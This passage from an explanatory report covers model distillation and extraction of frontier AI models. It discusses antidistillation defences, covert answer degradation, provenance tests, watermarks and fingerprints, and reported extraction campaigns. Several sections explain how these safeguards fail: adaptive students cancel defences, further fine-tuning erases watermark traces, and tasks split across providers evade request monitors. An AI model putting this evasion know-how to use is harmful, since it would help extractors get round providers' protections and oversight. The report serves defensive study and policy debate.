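Δ(x) ≈ [log p(x) in the worse copy − log p(x) in the proxy] / ε

If the worse copy gives a token a higher probability than the original proxy does, training on that token would make a student more like the worse copy. The provider only has to run two small models alongside the teacher to get these estimates for every possible token at once.

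They tested this on school and competition mathematics with a 7-billion-parameter teacher and a 3-billion-parameter student from a different family than the proxy. At one setting, the teacher still solved 70% of the problems, while the student did worse than before training. Raising the temperature, which makes the teacher's writing more random, harmed the student that much only when the teacher's accuracy fell to 20%.

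The method is much better than random noise, but it still makes the teacher worse. *What Does It Mean to Break a Distillation Defense?* (Libon, Peetathawatchai and colleagues, 2026) reports roughly a 40% loss of accuracy in the student for a 20% loss in the teacher. Few providers would accept the teacher's loss for all their customers, so they might prefer to use the method only on accounts they suspect of extraction.

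### Students that adapt

Savani and colleagues assumed that the extractor would train on everything it collected, with equal weight. Allouah and colleagues, at Stanford and elsewhere, modelled the contest as a game in which the student responds to the defence. Let v be the value of an example, meaning how much training on it would help the student. The best moves for the two sides are mirror images:

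teacher: probability of releasing a reply ∝ usual probability × exp(−λv)

student: weight in training ∝ probability of release × exp(ηv)

The teacher makes valuable replies rarer, by an amount that depends on λ, and the student gives more weight to the valuable ones it receives, by an amount that depends on η. Putting the first line into the second gives:

weight in training ∝ usual probability × exp[(η − λ)v]

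If η equals λ, the student cancels the defence completely. In practice it can't do so exactly, because it has to estimate v and can only reweight the replies it received. But this kind of defence is fragile, because the same property that leads the provider to suppress a reply also leads the student to give it more weight if it gets through.

In the experiments, adaptive students reached about 50% higher accuracy, in relative terms, than ordinary ones against the best existing defences (about 45% instead of 30%, for example). Allouah and colleagues regard this gain as a lower limit, since their students only reweighted text they already had and sent no new requests. They also built a faster defence, which made generation on one mathematics test take about 1.6 times as long as usual, compared with 2.9 times for the leading method. It left the reasoning more readable and protected the teacher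 nearly as well against adaptive students, partly because the leading method had lost much of its apparent advantage against them.

Libon and colleagues argue that such a defence can be judged only against a specified extractor. They describe an extractor by the number of requests it can make, the number of different prompts it has, and what the provider's interface lets it do and see. Even with the weak extractor that Savani and colleagues had assumed, simple cleaning of the collected text raised the student's accuracy significantly. Libon and colleagues warn that a defence that has passed only an easy test could reassure companies and regulators who rely on it, and draw money away from better protection.

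*Distillation Defenses Easily Break After Reinforcement Learning*, a 2026 paper that tested antidistillation sampling at three strengths, also concludes that the protection often does not last once the student model is trained further with reinforcement learning. *Antidistillation is Cheap* (2026) is a partial exception. Its defence corrupts the style of the reasoning instead, and the protection survived paraphrasing by an older rewriting model. The result would be stronger if the protection also survived an extractor who knew about the defence. All of this research used small models and mostly mathematics, so the exact numbers may not hold for a frontier model and a large student.

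### Changing answers in secret

The joint advisory suggests that providers respond to suspected campaigns by varying their responses, limiting the depth of reasoning, giving correct information by different routes or introducing inconsistencies of style. It also suggests moving suspected operators to a less capable model without telling them. Once providers have confirmed a campaign, they can alter the responses, again without notice.

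It also mentions differential privacy, which adds controlled noise to a model's outputs, and notes that stronger noise makes the model less accurate and useful. Differential privacy seems poorly suited to limiting extraction. It is good at hiding whether a particular record was in a dataset, but it leaves general patterns intact, and a skill is a general pattern across thousands of answers.

Secretly degrading answers appeals to providers because an operator who gets an error message knows the account is finished, while one who gets slightly worse answers may keep paying for them and train a worse model. But an honest customer whose answers are secretly degraded won't know to complain or appeal. In the base-rate example, a provider that did this to every flagged account would give worse answers to nearly 10,000 honest customers, some of whom might be using them to choose a solvent or check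 a dose.

Safety researchers are especially likely to be mistaken for extractors, because their evaluations look similar to extraction. They send many similar prompts on a narrow subject, often through several accounts, and may ask the model to explain its reasoning. If the provider secretly passes those requests to a weaker model, the evaluators will publish results for a model that nobody else uses, and could easily report that a dangerous capability is absent. The advisory says providers should inform safety researchers and third-party evaluators when they change a model's behaviour. That helps those with a formal arrangement, but a provider cannot warn an independent researcher whom it has mistaken for an extractor.

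Covert measures already reach ordinary customers. Libon and colleagues cite a leak of the source code for Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool, which showed that the service silently added invented tool definitions to customers' sessions. These additions presumably make the session records less useful for training and may not harm ordinary users, but customers learned of them only through the leak.

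On present evidence, covertly degrading responses seems hard to justify when an account is only suspected of extraction. It harms people who can't detect it, and adaptive students can partly undo the protection it gives. It is easier to justify once a provider has linked an account to a campaign through payments and infrastructure as well as the content of its requests, because few honest customers would then be affected. Even then, the provider could close the account instead, so covert degradation would have to achieve something that a ban does not.

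### Vetting and shared indicators

Checking who customers are before they get access avoids some of these problems. Anthropic has tightened verification for educational accounts, security research programmes and start-ups, which it says extractors exploited most often. The advisory recommends stronger identity checks and closer monitoring of single subscriptions that send as much traffic as a large company. These checks mainly burden people with little money or no well-known employer, whom the educational, research and start-up programmes were meant to help. Toner (2026) testified to the American Senate that companies have to balance preventing misuse against easy access to their products.

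Providers also exchange indicators, such as the addresses, domains, intermediaries and timing patterns linked to a campaign. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google have agreed to share information about extraction attempts, according to Built In's *America’s Biggest AI Players Are Teaming Up to Block Chinese Model Theft*. A few hundred unusual requests at each company may seem insignificant until the companies discover that they all came through the same intermediary. But if one company wrongly lists an honest customer, the others could come to suspect that customer too.

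### Judging requests together

Most of these methods target people who want large amounts of training data. Consultation, the live method that Russinovich and colleagues tested, leaves a much smaller trace because the attacker needs only a few answers, each about an ordinary piece of work. A monitor therefore has to assess what a series of requests could accomplish together. In 2025, Yueh-Han and colleagues proposed a monitor that does this by evaluating each new request alongside the earlier ones. For example, a request for code that searches a network might seem harmless by itself but suspicious after requests for code that copies files and code that runs unnoticed.

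Checking a series of requests together costs more than checking each one alone. Looking further back is also more intrusive, since the provider has to keep and reread what customers wrote. These checks also create false alarms of their own. A company that tests other firms' security, or a student on a security course, might send the same series of requests as an attacker for legitimate reasons.

The more basic limit is that no provider sees the whole task, because an attacker can send different pieces to different companies. Shared indicators don't solve this, because they identify only accounts and networks that somebody already suspects. To judge the pieces together, the companies would have to pool the content of their customers' conversations. That would be a drastic step, and it would still miss any work done on the attacker's own computer.

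How much a provider can detect therefore depends heavily on the route. The three campaigns Anthropic reported totaled more than 16 million exchanges, enough to detect patterns even from very weak signs. But most of the chemistry experiments used only as many answers as a single busy customer might collect in normal work. Consultation can take as few as three requests, which in the earlier calculation would improve the odds only from 1:332 to about 1:287.

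## How a finished model can be traced to its source

An investigator without access to a provider's account records can still examine the finished model. A provenance test checks whether the model's developer started from a particular model's weights or trained on that model's outputs. Fine-tuning Llama, for example, usually changes its weights only a little, so the new weights still resemble the originals. But if someone trains Llama on Claude's answers, the resulting weights show no direct link to Claude, because the training never uses Claude's weights.

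The student model in the chemistry experiment by Kaunismaa and colleagues fits both descriptions. A comparison of weights would correctly identify it as a modified Llama and reveal nothing about Claude. (Consultation produces no new model, so it leaves nothing to test.)

### Models built from known weights

Hugging Face, a site where developers share models, had about 2.9 million model repositories in July 2026. According to *modelDNA* (2026), the record of which model came from which depends almost entirely on uploaders' honesty.

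Comparing two models' weight files is often enough to check whether one was derived from the other. Training starts from random weights, so separately trained models should not match number for number, even if they learned from the same text. In September 2024, volunteers made this comparison for Reflection-70B, which its makers had marketed as a breakthrough fine-tune, and found that the weights did not support the claims made about it.

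A similarity score means little unless the investigator knows how similar unrelated models can be. *Training Leaves Traces* (2026) reports that models with no common origin share some patterns because training tends to produce them, so its test separates those patterns from patterns specific to one model.

*Independence Tests for Language Models* (2025) describes a test of whether two models are related, which gives exact p-values if the models meet certain assumptions. A p-value is the probability of seeing evidence at least this strong if the models are unrelated. The tester makes many artificial copies of one model, for instance by reordering its internal units, and counts how many resemble the suspect model as closely as the original does. If the two models are unrelated, the original should resemble the suspect no more closely than the copies do. If it is a closer match than all of 999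 copies, the p-value is 1 in 1,000. The test still works after long fine-tuning. A second test compares the models' internal activity, which makes it harder to fool by rearranging the weights, but its p-values are not exact.

These tests can work without reading a whole model. *modelDNA* reads only 100 to 300 megabytes from a model with 7 billion parameters, roughly 1% or 2% of a typical file. It can also estimate the proportion each source model contributed to a merged model. It gives no verdict in borderline cases, because its designers consider a false accusation worse than a missed copy.

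If the suspect model's owner keeps the weights private, the investigator has to rely on the model's outputs. *Model Provenance Testing for Large Language Models* (Nikolić, Baluta and Saxena, 2025) describes a test that gives the suspect and its alleged parent the same short, unpredictable prompts and counts how often both produce the same next token. Unrelated models can also agree by coincidence, so the test compares the suspect with unrelated control models too. For example, if the suspect agrees with its alleged parent on 62% of prompts and with no control model on more than 48%, the higher agreement is hard to explain unless the suspect and the alleged parent are related.

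Nikolić and colleagues tried this method on more than 600 models with up to 4 billion parameters. It found 80% to 90% of the derived models, and it was correct for 90% to 95% of the models it identified as derived. They warn that models trained on similar data may agree for that reason alone. They did not test the method against a developer who was trying to hide the parent model.

A developer can also use the order of its model's training data to test whether a suspect model derives from its own. *Blackbox Model Provenance via Palimpsestic Membership Inference* (2025) describes exact statistical tests that do this without the suspect's weights. The tester needs at least part of the training record, which companies are often reluctant to share, and either a lot of text from the suspect or the means to retrain several models.

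Two models can resemble each other even if neither was copied from the other. If two companies separately fine-tune the same Llama model, for example, the results will be similar. An investigator therefore has to compare both models with Llama before accusing either company of copying.

### Watermarks that pass to a student

When a student model started from someone else's weights, the remaining evidence of its teacher is in the student's writing. Training on a teacher's text makes the student more likely to pick the same tokens, and it passes on even small preferences that don't affect meaning. Watermarking deliberately adds such preferences to the teacher's output.

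In one common watermark design, software uses a secret key and the last few tokens to mark part of the vocabulary as "green", then makes the green tokens slightly more likely to come next. The text looks ordinary, but anyone with the key can work out which tokens were green and count them. Sander, Fernandez and colleagues showed in *Watermarking Makes Language Models Radioactive* (2024) that a student model trained on such text picks up a faint version of the same bias.

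Suppose an investigator scores T tokens of the student's writing, of which g are green, and that a model with no trace of the watermark would choose green tokens with probability p. The test is:

z = (g − pT) / √(Tp(1 − p))

The result, z, is the number of standard deviations by which the count exceeds chance. With 5,200 green tokens out of 10,000 and p = 0.5, z = (5,200 − 5,000) / √2,500 = 200 / 50 = 4. A model with no link to the source would score that high about once in 30,000 tests. The same 52% in a sample of only 1,000 tokens gives z = 1.3, which would happen by chance about one time in ten. With a million tokens, 50.2% is enough to reach z = 4, so an investigator who collects enough text can detect even a very weak trace.

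The formula treats each token as a separate piece of evidence, which is wrong if the model repeats itself or copies watermarked phrases from the investigator's prompts. Sander and colleagues tested this on models that had never trained on watermarked text. When they counted the repeats, the text-only test gave an average p-value below 10⁻³⁰, overwhelming evidence for training that had not happened. Excluding the repeats removed the false alarm.

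In the main experiment, a Llama 2 model wrote 100,000 instructions and answers. The researchers then fine-tuned an older Llama model, the student, on mixtures of watermarked and unmarked text. With access to the student's token probabilities, they got a p-value below 10⁻⁵ when only 5% of the training data carried the watermark. With the student's text alone, they needed about 10%. If they knew which answers the student had trained on, 1% was enough, but a provider would seldom know that.

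Chang, Elsahar and colleagues at Meta developed a stronger text-only test in *Watermark Basins* (2026). They run the student's answers through a small model that was not trained on watermarked text, and calculate how training on those answers would change its weights. They do the same with text that the teacher wrote using the real key and 999 decoy keys, and subtract the changes that ordinary models' text also produces. If the student's text matches the real key more closely than it matches any decoy, the p-value is 1 in 1,000.

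They tested this on 1,200 students of a teacher that used TextSeal, a watermark designed partly to expose distillation (Sander, Chang and colleagues, *TextSeal*, 2026). At a false-positive rate of 0.1%, the new test caught 79% of the students when the watermark depended on one preceding token, compared with 29% for the older test. When the watermark depended on three tokens, the new test caught 45% and the older one 1.3%. With three tokens, the new test also did no better than chance if 10% or less of the training data carried the watermark. A student trained on a little of one teacher's text and a lot from elsewhere could therefore easily go unnoticed.

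Later training can also hide the trace. Chang and colleagues trained some of the students further on unmarked data and retested them, this time with the one-token watermark and a false-positive rate of 1%. Their test had detected every student of this type before the extra training.

| Further training | Change in school mathematics score | New test, text only | Older test, text only | Test using the weights |
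|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fine-tuning on general reasoning | +4.8 points | 1% | 15% | 82% |
| Fine-tuning on mathematics in several languages | +7.0 points | 16% | 34% | 97% |
| Reinforcement learning on mathematics | +2.4 points | 100% | 42% | 100% |

Reinforcement learning barely affected the new test's performance, but fine-tuning on general reasoning reduced it to chance, and the older test did better after either kind of fine-tuning. The last column shows that the trace was still in the weights, though that test is idealised because it used the exact answers each student had learned from. The students in the first two rows became better at mathematics as the trace in their text faded, which suggests that a student can avoid detection without giving up the skill it was meant to learn, contrary to what Chang and colleagues argue. Pan, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Can LLM Watermarks Robustly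 Prevent Unauthorized Knowledge Distillation?*, also report that someone can deliberately remove an inherited watermark.

A negative result is weak evidence that a model does not come from the suspected source, especially if the investigator tested it on a different subject from the one it was trained on. The new test detected student models trained on mathematics when it used mathematics problems, but when it used everyday chat, it flagged only about as many as expected by chance.

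Text from recent Claude models carries a watermark. Anthropic says that EU rules have required providers to mark AI-generated content since August 2026, and that other major developers will also add watermarks. According to an Anthropic help page, the mark may be unreliable on six older models under some settings.

Anthropic's watermark carries no information about the customer or the conversation. If it appeared in a student model, it could show that the model had learned from Claude's text, but not who collected the text or whether they had permission. Customers also publish what Claude writes, and other developers gather it from the web without opening an account. As marked text spreads, a faint trace will become weaker evidence of deliberate distillation. A strong trace confined to one valuable skill would be harder to explain by text gathered from the web.

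### Fingerprints planted for later detection

A watermark designed to identify text isn't necessarily the one a student learns best. Xu, Robey and colleagues (2026), in *Antidistillation Fingerprinting*, adapted antidistillation sampling, which Savani and colleagues had designed to make a teacher's answers poor training data. Xu and colleagues use a small proxy model to choose tokens that will teach the student to prefer green ones. They adjust each token's score in proportion to:

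Δ(x) = q(x) × (1 − L) if x is green, and −q(x) × L if it is not

Here q(x) is the proxy's probability for the token, and L is the total probability it gives to all green tokens. If L is 0.5, a green token with a probability of 0.4 gets a boost of 0.2, while one with a probability of 0.01 gets only 0.005. An ordinary watermark boosts both equally, which pushes the teacher towards odd words that the student would rarely write.

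The two methods were tested on school mathematics, using only the student's text, with a student from a different model family than the proxy. The new method detected 55% of the students and the ordinary watermark detected 24%. There were no false positives among 100 students trained on unmarked answers, though a true false-positive rate of up to about 3% would be consistent with that. The paper also uses a more cautious formula for the p-value, exp[−2T(g/T − p)²]. For 5,200 green tokens out of 10,000, it gives about 1 in 3,000, roughly ten times the figure from the z test.

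The fingerprint reduced the teacher's accuracy. At the strength Xu and colleagues tested, the teacher solved 67% of the problems, compared with about 80% at a weaker setting. They therefore expect providers to mark only suspicious traffic, but then the student may train on a mixture of marked and unmarked answers, which weakens the evidence.

The owner of an open-weight model can plant a fingerprint in it, so that models derived from it give recognisable responses to certain prompts. *From Bits to Beliefs* (2026) spreads an identifying code over many responses and adds error correction, so the owner can still read the code if some responses change. The code remained readable after the model was merged with another by each of four methods, even when the fingerprinted model contributed only 40% of the mixture.

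*EverTracer* (2025) tested its fingerprint against pruning, which deletes part of a model's weights. Under three of the four pruning methods, the fingerprint's success rate fell below 30%. A statistical score, on which 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect separation, stayed above 0.74. The paper calls this a strong signal, but it seems like weak evidence for a public accusation. These fingerprints are also better suited to catching copied weights than distillation, because a student model trained on ordinary answers would probably never see the planted responses.

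The planted signal can also be an invented fact. In *Robust Data Watermarking in Language Models by Injecting Fictitious Knowledge*, Cui, Wei and colleagues (2025) write passages about something that doesn't exist and add them to a body of text. A model that later knows the invented details must have learned them from that text or from a copy of it. This method suits a publisher better than a chatbot company, which would have to tell its customers things that aren't true.

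Someone could also forge a watermark. *On the Learnability of Watermarks for Language Models* (2023) showed that models can learn to write watermarked text themselves, and warned that an adversary could use this to blame a developer for damaging text it never produced. Forged text in public training data might also make a student model look as if it was trained on the outputs of the developer's model when it wasn't.

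### Comparing a student with suspected teachers

Most existing models learned from text without a watermark. For these, Rawat, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Reference-Based Distillation Detection in LLMs*, compare the suspect with an earlier version of itself. They collect answers from each possible teacher and calculate:

score = earlier version's loss on the teacher's answers − suspect's loss on the same answers

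Suppose the loss on teacher A's answers falls from 1.10 in the earlier version to 0.80 in the suspect, while the loss on teacher B's answers falls from 0.70 to 0.60. The suspect predicts B's answers better than A's, but perhaps only because B's plain style is easy for any model to predict. The suspect has moved further towards A, because its loss fell by 0.30 on A's answers and by only 0.10 on B's.

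The method picked the right teacher out of four for all 19 students the researchers trained. It also picked DeepSeek-R1 out of ten candidates for all seven public models known to have learned from it. The method needs the suspect model's token probabilities and a suitable earlier version of that model, which outsiders often can't get. It also needs the teacher's reasoning, and it never identified R1 when the researchers used only R1's final answers. A provider that hides its model's reasoning makes this test much harder for outsiders, though the provider could run it using its own records.

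Finding the best match among several teachers is easier than telling whether any of them is the real one. The researchers required the top candidate to lead the second by a minimum margin. When they set this margin using other students of the same teachers, the test detected 13 of the 19 students and produced no false matches after the true teacher was removed from the list. When the teacher was new to the test, it matched 5 of the 19 students to the wrong one.

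A shared teacher can mislead the test too. If OpenAI's o1 had taught both R1 and gpt-oss, then gpt-oss might look like a student of R1. Rawat and colleagues ran into almost exactly this problem. The closest matches for gpt-oss were R1 and a preview of Alibaba's QwQ-32B, but R1 itself showed signs of having learned from o1. They also had no suitable earlier version of gpt-oss and had to use GPT-2 XL, a much older model, so they call the result highly uncertain. (One of the researchers works at OpenAI, which has accused DeepSeek of distilling its models.)

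Their result for the finished QwQ-32B is clearer. R1, which DeepSeek released between QwQ's preview and final versions, was the best match by a wide margin. But they present R1 only as a possible source, because many of the candidates may have learned from one another. *Which Models Are Our Models Built On?* (2026) audits such hidden dependencies.

Chen and Du (2026), in *Poster*, calibrate their test by training comparison models. Some learn from the suspected teacher's reasoning and others only from reference answers, and the investigator checks which group the suspect model resembles. In a small study with one teacher and one type of student, the test identified every distilled model at a 2% significance level. But the non-distilled models had not learned from any teacher's reasoning, so the study doesn't show whether the test can tell one teacher's students from another's.

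### Style and claimed identity

The simplest way to trace a student model to its teacher is to look for the teacher's phrases in the student's answers. *Who Taught You That?* (Wadhwa, Shaib et al., 2025) found that shared word sequences were an unreliable way to identify the teacher. Grammatical patterns, such as often writing an adjective, a noun and a verb in that order, were a better indication.

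*Quantification of Large Language Model Distillation* (2025) combines a measure of how similar two models' responses are with a measure of how often adversarial prompts make a model contradict itself about who made it. The strictest count of these contradictions includes only answers in which the model claims to be another known model, such as Claude or GPT.

A model's claim to be another model attracts attention but is poor evidence of its source. In July 2026, SoylentNews carried a report on two Chinese open-weight models, Z.ai's GLM 5.2 and Moonshot's Kimi K3, which sometimes called themselves Claude. The researchers, Benji Berczi and Kyuhee Kim, found that the name could affect behaviour. GLM gave uncensored answers to 17% of questions that are sensitive in China by default, and to 85% when told it was Claude. Kimi's censorship barely changed. Berczi and Kim concluded that the models'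 weights contained an idea of Claude, but that this did not prove distillation.

A model could learn to call itself Claude from conversations that people posted online, from another model that had already learned to do so, or from Claude itself. DeepSeek, for example, found many answers by OpenAI's models in its pretraining data. If models that had only read such conversations claimed to be Claude half as often as models distilled from Claude, the claim would only double the odds that a model was distilled from Claude. A developer can also train the claim away, so its absence is even weaker evidence that a model was not distilled. Kimi stopped calling itself Claude unprompted after 20 July.

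### Where a model learned and what it can do

Conclusive proof of a model's origin does not show how dangerous the model is. In one of Rawat and colleagues' experiments, 32 training examples were enough to identify the teacher but far too few to transfer much skill. Chang and colleagues trained some students based on Gemma 2 2B that learned very little of their teacher's mathematics, solving only about 11% of school mathematics problems after distillation. The older watermark test still detected 88% of these students at a false-positive rate of 0.1%.

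The student models that Chang and colleagues trained further on general reasoning became better at mathematics, and the new test could no longer distinguish their text from that of models not derived from the source.

For safety, provenance mainly helps evaluators decide what to examine. A model descended from one with known dangerous abilities should be examined early, and a strong watermark trace in its chemistry answers would suggest testing chemistry first. Provenance tests can show where a model learned, but finding out what it can do requires a capability test with the model's refusals removed. A model with no detected link to another needs that capability test just as much, because its own developer could have taught it the same skill.

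## How much transfer has happened, and how much it matters

The best-documented transfers outside the laboratory are campaigns that American AI companies accuse Chinese developers of running against their models. There is good evidence that the developers collected the models' answers in bulk. Experts disagree about how much those answers improved the developers' own models, and there is even less evidence about whether dangerous skills were passed on or anyone was harmed.

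### The reported campaigns

Anthropic's February 2026 disclosure concerned three companies. In June, it wrote to two American senators about a larger campaign by operators linked to Alibaba, which makes the Qwen models, according to eWeek's *Anthropic Accuses Alibaba of Extracting 28M Claude Responses*. In September, Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) described activity by seven Chinese companies and gave volumes for five. Google has also described a campaign but did not name who ran it, CNAS notes. A joint advisory from three American agencies names six companies, according to CyberScoop's *Feds accuse China of 'systematic' distillation of U.S. AI models*.

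| Reported by | Alleged operator | Period of activity | Volume | Accounts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, February 2026 | MiniMax, Moonshot, DeepSeek | Not given | Over 16 million exchanges (13 million, 3.4 million and 150,000) | About 24,000 |
| Google, early 2026 | Not named | Not given | Over 100,000 prompts | Not given |
| Anthropic, June 2026 | Alibaba | 22 April to 5 June | 28.8 million exchanges | About 25,000 |
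| Anthropic, September 2026 | Alibaba | May to July | Over 151 million exchanges | Nearly 5,000 in the first of two pools |
| | Moonshot | May to July | Over 23 million | 5,380 in one ten-day period |
| | DeepSeek | 14 days in July | Over 12.1 million | Not given |
| | Zhipu (Z.ai) | 17 days in June and July | Over 3.4 million | 273 in one ten-day period |
| | Xiaomi | 20 days in March and April | Over 400,000 | More than 1,500 |
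| OpenAI, September 2026 | A core cluster linked to Moonshot | 1 to 28 July | 16,000 requests on 24 and 25 July | More than 4,000 users |
| American agencies, September 2026 | DeepSeek, Moonshot, Alibaba, MiniMax, StepFun, Z.ai | Since late 2024 | Billions of tokens, millions of requests | Not given |

Adding the two figures for Alibaba together could count some exchanges twice, because both cover the weeks from 1 May to 5 June. Anthropic's September report doesn't mention the June count, so the number of separate exchanges is between 151 million (if the later total includes nearly everything in the earlier one) and 180 million (if it includes none of it).

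The daily rates make the overlap plausible. The June count averages 640,000 exchanges a day, and at that rate about 23 million of them date from 1 May onwards. If those are part of the 151 million, the other 128 million came in the eight weeks to the end of July, at about 2.3 million a day, which is below the peak of nearly 3 million a day that Anthropic reports. Alibaba may have sped up after June, or Anthropic may have later traced more of the earlier traffic to it. The account numbers fit less well, because the June letter counted about 25,000 accounts, while the September report describes one pool of nearly 5,000 and a second of unstated size.

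The September figures for the five companies come to about 190 million exchanges, but an exchange isn't necessarily a training example. Zhipu used most of its traffic to clean up reasoning it had already collected. Alibaba also used Claude to help build its training software. Anthropic says that Moonshot and DeepSeek secretly passed some of their own customers' requests to Claude and presented its replies as their own models' output. Moonshot relayed almost 300,000 requests this way in one ten-day period and saved at least some of the exchanges. If it kept up that pace from May to July, relayed requests would make up about an eighth of its 23 million exchanges.

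The figures are also incomplete, because they cover only what the providers noticed, and some companies get transcripts without contacting a provider. SenseTime bought records of other people's conversations with Claude from data vendors, and Anthropic says MiniMax set up a resale service through a shell company, apparently to collect its customers' conversations.

Researcher Nathan Lambert's February essay for Interconnects, *How much does distillation really matter for Chinese LLMs?*, estimates that the first disclosure involved between 150 and 400 billion tokens, assuming 10,000 to 25,000 tokens per exchange. The same assumption would put the September total at roughly 2 to 5 trillion, which makes the agencies' "billions of tokens" look like a very loose minimum. Lambert compares the February volume with Olmo 3, an open model he worked on, whose developers had about 20 billion tokens of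 example answers for fine-tuning. The chemistry experiment by Kaunismaa and colleagues used about 10 million. The collected text was therefore enough to matter even if only a small fraction of it was good.

OpenAI's case is much smaller and less certain. Tom's Hardware reports that the requests were attempts to extract reasoning and did not necessarily succeed.

### Denials and interests

China's Ministry of Commerce rejects the accusations in *Ministry of Commerce Press Spokesperson Answers Reporter's Question* (2026), saying they lack "any actual evidence". It points to the very short interval between the release of American frontier models and Chinese ones, and it accuses the United States of a double standard because many American companies have themselves distilled Chinese models. Moonshot also denied in July that Kimi K3 was a product of distillation.

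The charge of a double standard is partly fair, but the cases aren't quite alike. *America's Open-Model Paradox*, from the investment firm Sequoia Capital, describes how the American company Thinking Machines began fine-tuning its Inkling model with text from Moonshot's Kimi K2.5. That was lawful, whereas the terms for Claude and GPT forbid the equivalent. But the American companies wrote those terms themselves, and they have trained on plenty of other people's writing. CyberScoop notes that authors, artists and publishers are suing several of them over it.

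The accusers also have much to gain. Chinese models compete with theirs and cost far less. Kimi K3 costs $15 per million output tokens and Claude Fable costs $50, according to Fortune (2026). Anthropic uses its findings to argue for limits on chip exports to China, which would hold back the same competitors. Caixin Global's *AI Distillation in China Leaves US Tech Giants at Odds* (2026) reports that OpenAI and Anthropic did much to promote the agencies' investigation, so the advisory is not fully independent support for their accusations.

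Their opponents also have a stake in the debate. In July, Nvidia's chief executive published a letter, co-signed by Meta, Microsoft, Dell and Hugging Face, that urged policymakers not to confuse ordinary distillation with unauthorised extraction. Nvidia sells chips to people who train models, and Meta soon afterwards released Muse Glimmer, an open-weight model whose training relied on distillation. Lambert had made a similar complaint in an essay in May. According to bayesiansapien's summary, *The Distillation Panic* (2026), he objects to the phrase "distillation attacks" because it lumps a standard training method together with jailbreaking and false identities. The American government has since tried to make a similar distinction. Axios' *White House draws new AI line on China* (2026) reports that the administration accuses Moonshot of copying while defending open-weight models in general.

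No court has ruled on the disputed facts. A Chinese specialist in intellectual property told Caixin that the American companies lobby rather than sue because neither country's law clearly defines distillation.

Even so, the extraction very likely happened. Three competing American companies have reported it, and Anthropic's account includes details that would be odd to invent, such as a user who thought they were talking to Kimi but whose surveillance footage from Chengdu went to Claude. The exact volumes and some of the attributions are less certain.

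### Whether it made the students better

Distillation can make a model more capable, as Ren and colleagues showed in mathematics. But their student models were small and had little other training, whereas a company such as Moonshot has its own researchers, data and chips. The disagreement is over how much distilled answers add to these resources.

The American agencies take the strongest position, calling distillation "the core—not merely a supplement" of the Chinese companies' development strategy. They also dispute DeepSeek's statement that it trained a model for $5.6 million, arguing that the figure leaves out the true cost of data obtained from American models, as Help Net Security reports. They may well be right about the cost, but that doesn't show how much worse the model would have been without the data.

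CNAS argues that distillation has a large effect. The volumes in Anthropic's February report far exceed the 6.4 billion tokens of example answers that the research group Epoch AI estimates went into DeepSeek-R1. Chinese engineers have spoken of their industry's reliance on shortcuts. China has fewer firms that sell expert-written training data, so its developers need other sources. The developers are also well-funded companies in a fiercely competitive market, and CNAS says distillation would be "a remarkable strategic error" if it didn't help them.

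That last argument shows that the companies expect a benefit, but not necessarily a large one. Resold access is cheap, and some of it relies on stolen cards and keys, so even a modest improvement could justify the effort. The engineers' remarks are stronger evidence because they come from people who know the work, but CNAS cites only two of them.

CNAS also thinks the gains from distillation compound, because a model that has learned from better examples can solve more of the problems in reinforcement learning, and so learns more from that stage too. A developer that distills also uses less of its own computing power, since the American company's servers generate the examples. Lambert agrees on this last point, and calls distillation a shortcut to more computing power for anyone who can't buy enough.

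In February, Lambert judged that DeepSeek's 150,000 exchanges would have a negligible effect on its next model. Lambert thought the volumes for Moonshot and MiniMax were large enough to improve their models meaningfully, but still didn't consider distillation a crucial factor. One reason is that using another model's answers well is a research problem. Researchers have often found that a particular teacher model unexpectedly makes a student model worse.

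Reinforcement learning also limits how much a developer gains from copying another model's answers. In this kind of training, a model has to practise on its own attempts. Generating those attempts takes most of the computing, and another company's model can't do it instead. Lambert adds in a later essay, *How distillation is used today*, that copied answers help most at an earlier stage, when a model first learns to imitate good reasoning, and especially when it enters a subject where the American companies are far ahead. A long process of filtering and practice follows, and as companies put more effort into the practice, the copied answers account for less of the final result. The strongest model also often isn't the best teacher, so a developer could get much of the benefit from an open-weight model without using Claude or GPT.

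Some of Lambert's argument is out of date. Anthropic counted 12.1 million exchanges from DeepSeek in two weeks of July, about 80 times the number Lambert called negligible, though some were relayed customer requests. A provider's model can also help with reinforcement learning by grading the student's attempts. Lambert considers such graders messy and the best ones too expensive to use this way. The objection about expense is fair for Fable but weaker for cheaper models or stolen access. The argument that the student still has to do its own practice holds up better.

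The two sides disagree most directly about Kimi K3. The agencies say Moonshot extracted significant data from Claude Fable 5 to train it. Lambert thinks Fable 5 came out too late to have had much influence. Moonshot released K3 on 16 July, and a large model takes a long time to train. Anthropic's September report contains little evidence for the agencies' claim. Only one of its distillation cases involved a Fable- or Mythos-class model, and the attempt on Fable it describes was Zhipu's. Most of the requests Moonshot relayed went to Claude Opus. The agencies may have other evidence, and Moonshot could have added some Fable data near the end of training. But if K3 learned much from Claude, it was more likely from older models, and the ministry's point about short intervals between releases doesn't rule that out.

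Toner (2026), in *Testimony before the U.S. Senate Committee on the Judiciary*, takes a middle position. Toner, who heads a research centre at Georgetown University and used to sit on OpenAI's board, said that distillation clearly helps Chinese developers by letting them speed up or skip parts of the work, but that it can't reproduce a whole model and is unlikely to be the main reason they keep up. Toner also said that public information doesn't show how large the boost is. The larger volumes of distillation reported since that April testimony make a substantial boost more likely, but they don't show its size.

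Forecasts of what would happen without distillation differ too. Michael Kratsios, the White House's head of science policy, argued in April that models built on such "fragile foundations" may prove unreliable as defences improve, according to Axios' *U.S. accuses China of "industrial-scale" campaigns to steal AI secrets* (2026). Interconnected's *Why Do Some Chinese AI Labs Distill* predicts only a temporary setback, mostly for independent companies. Xiaomi and ByteDance, by contrast, get data from their own phones and video services.

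### The comparison that would settle it

Measuring the effect directly would require training the same model twice under the same conditions, once with the distilled data and once without it. CNAS points out that outsiders can't do this because the starting model, the developer's own data and the distilled data are all private, and each training run would cost hundreds of millions of dollars.

Two training runs, one with the distilled data and one without, wouldn't quite be enough to measure how much access to Claude helps. A company that lost access would replace the data with answers from its own models, open-weight models or hired experts. Suppose, for illustration, that a finished model scores 70 with the distilled data, 60 with nothing in its place, and 67 if the company spends the same money on a substitute. The distilled data would seem to add 10 points, but access to Claude would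 add only 3. If the company's models improve by a point a month anyway, that access saved it about three months.

The scores would also have to come from finished models, because reinforcement learning can shrink an early advantage, as it did in OpenAI's cybersecurity study.

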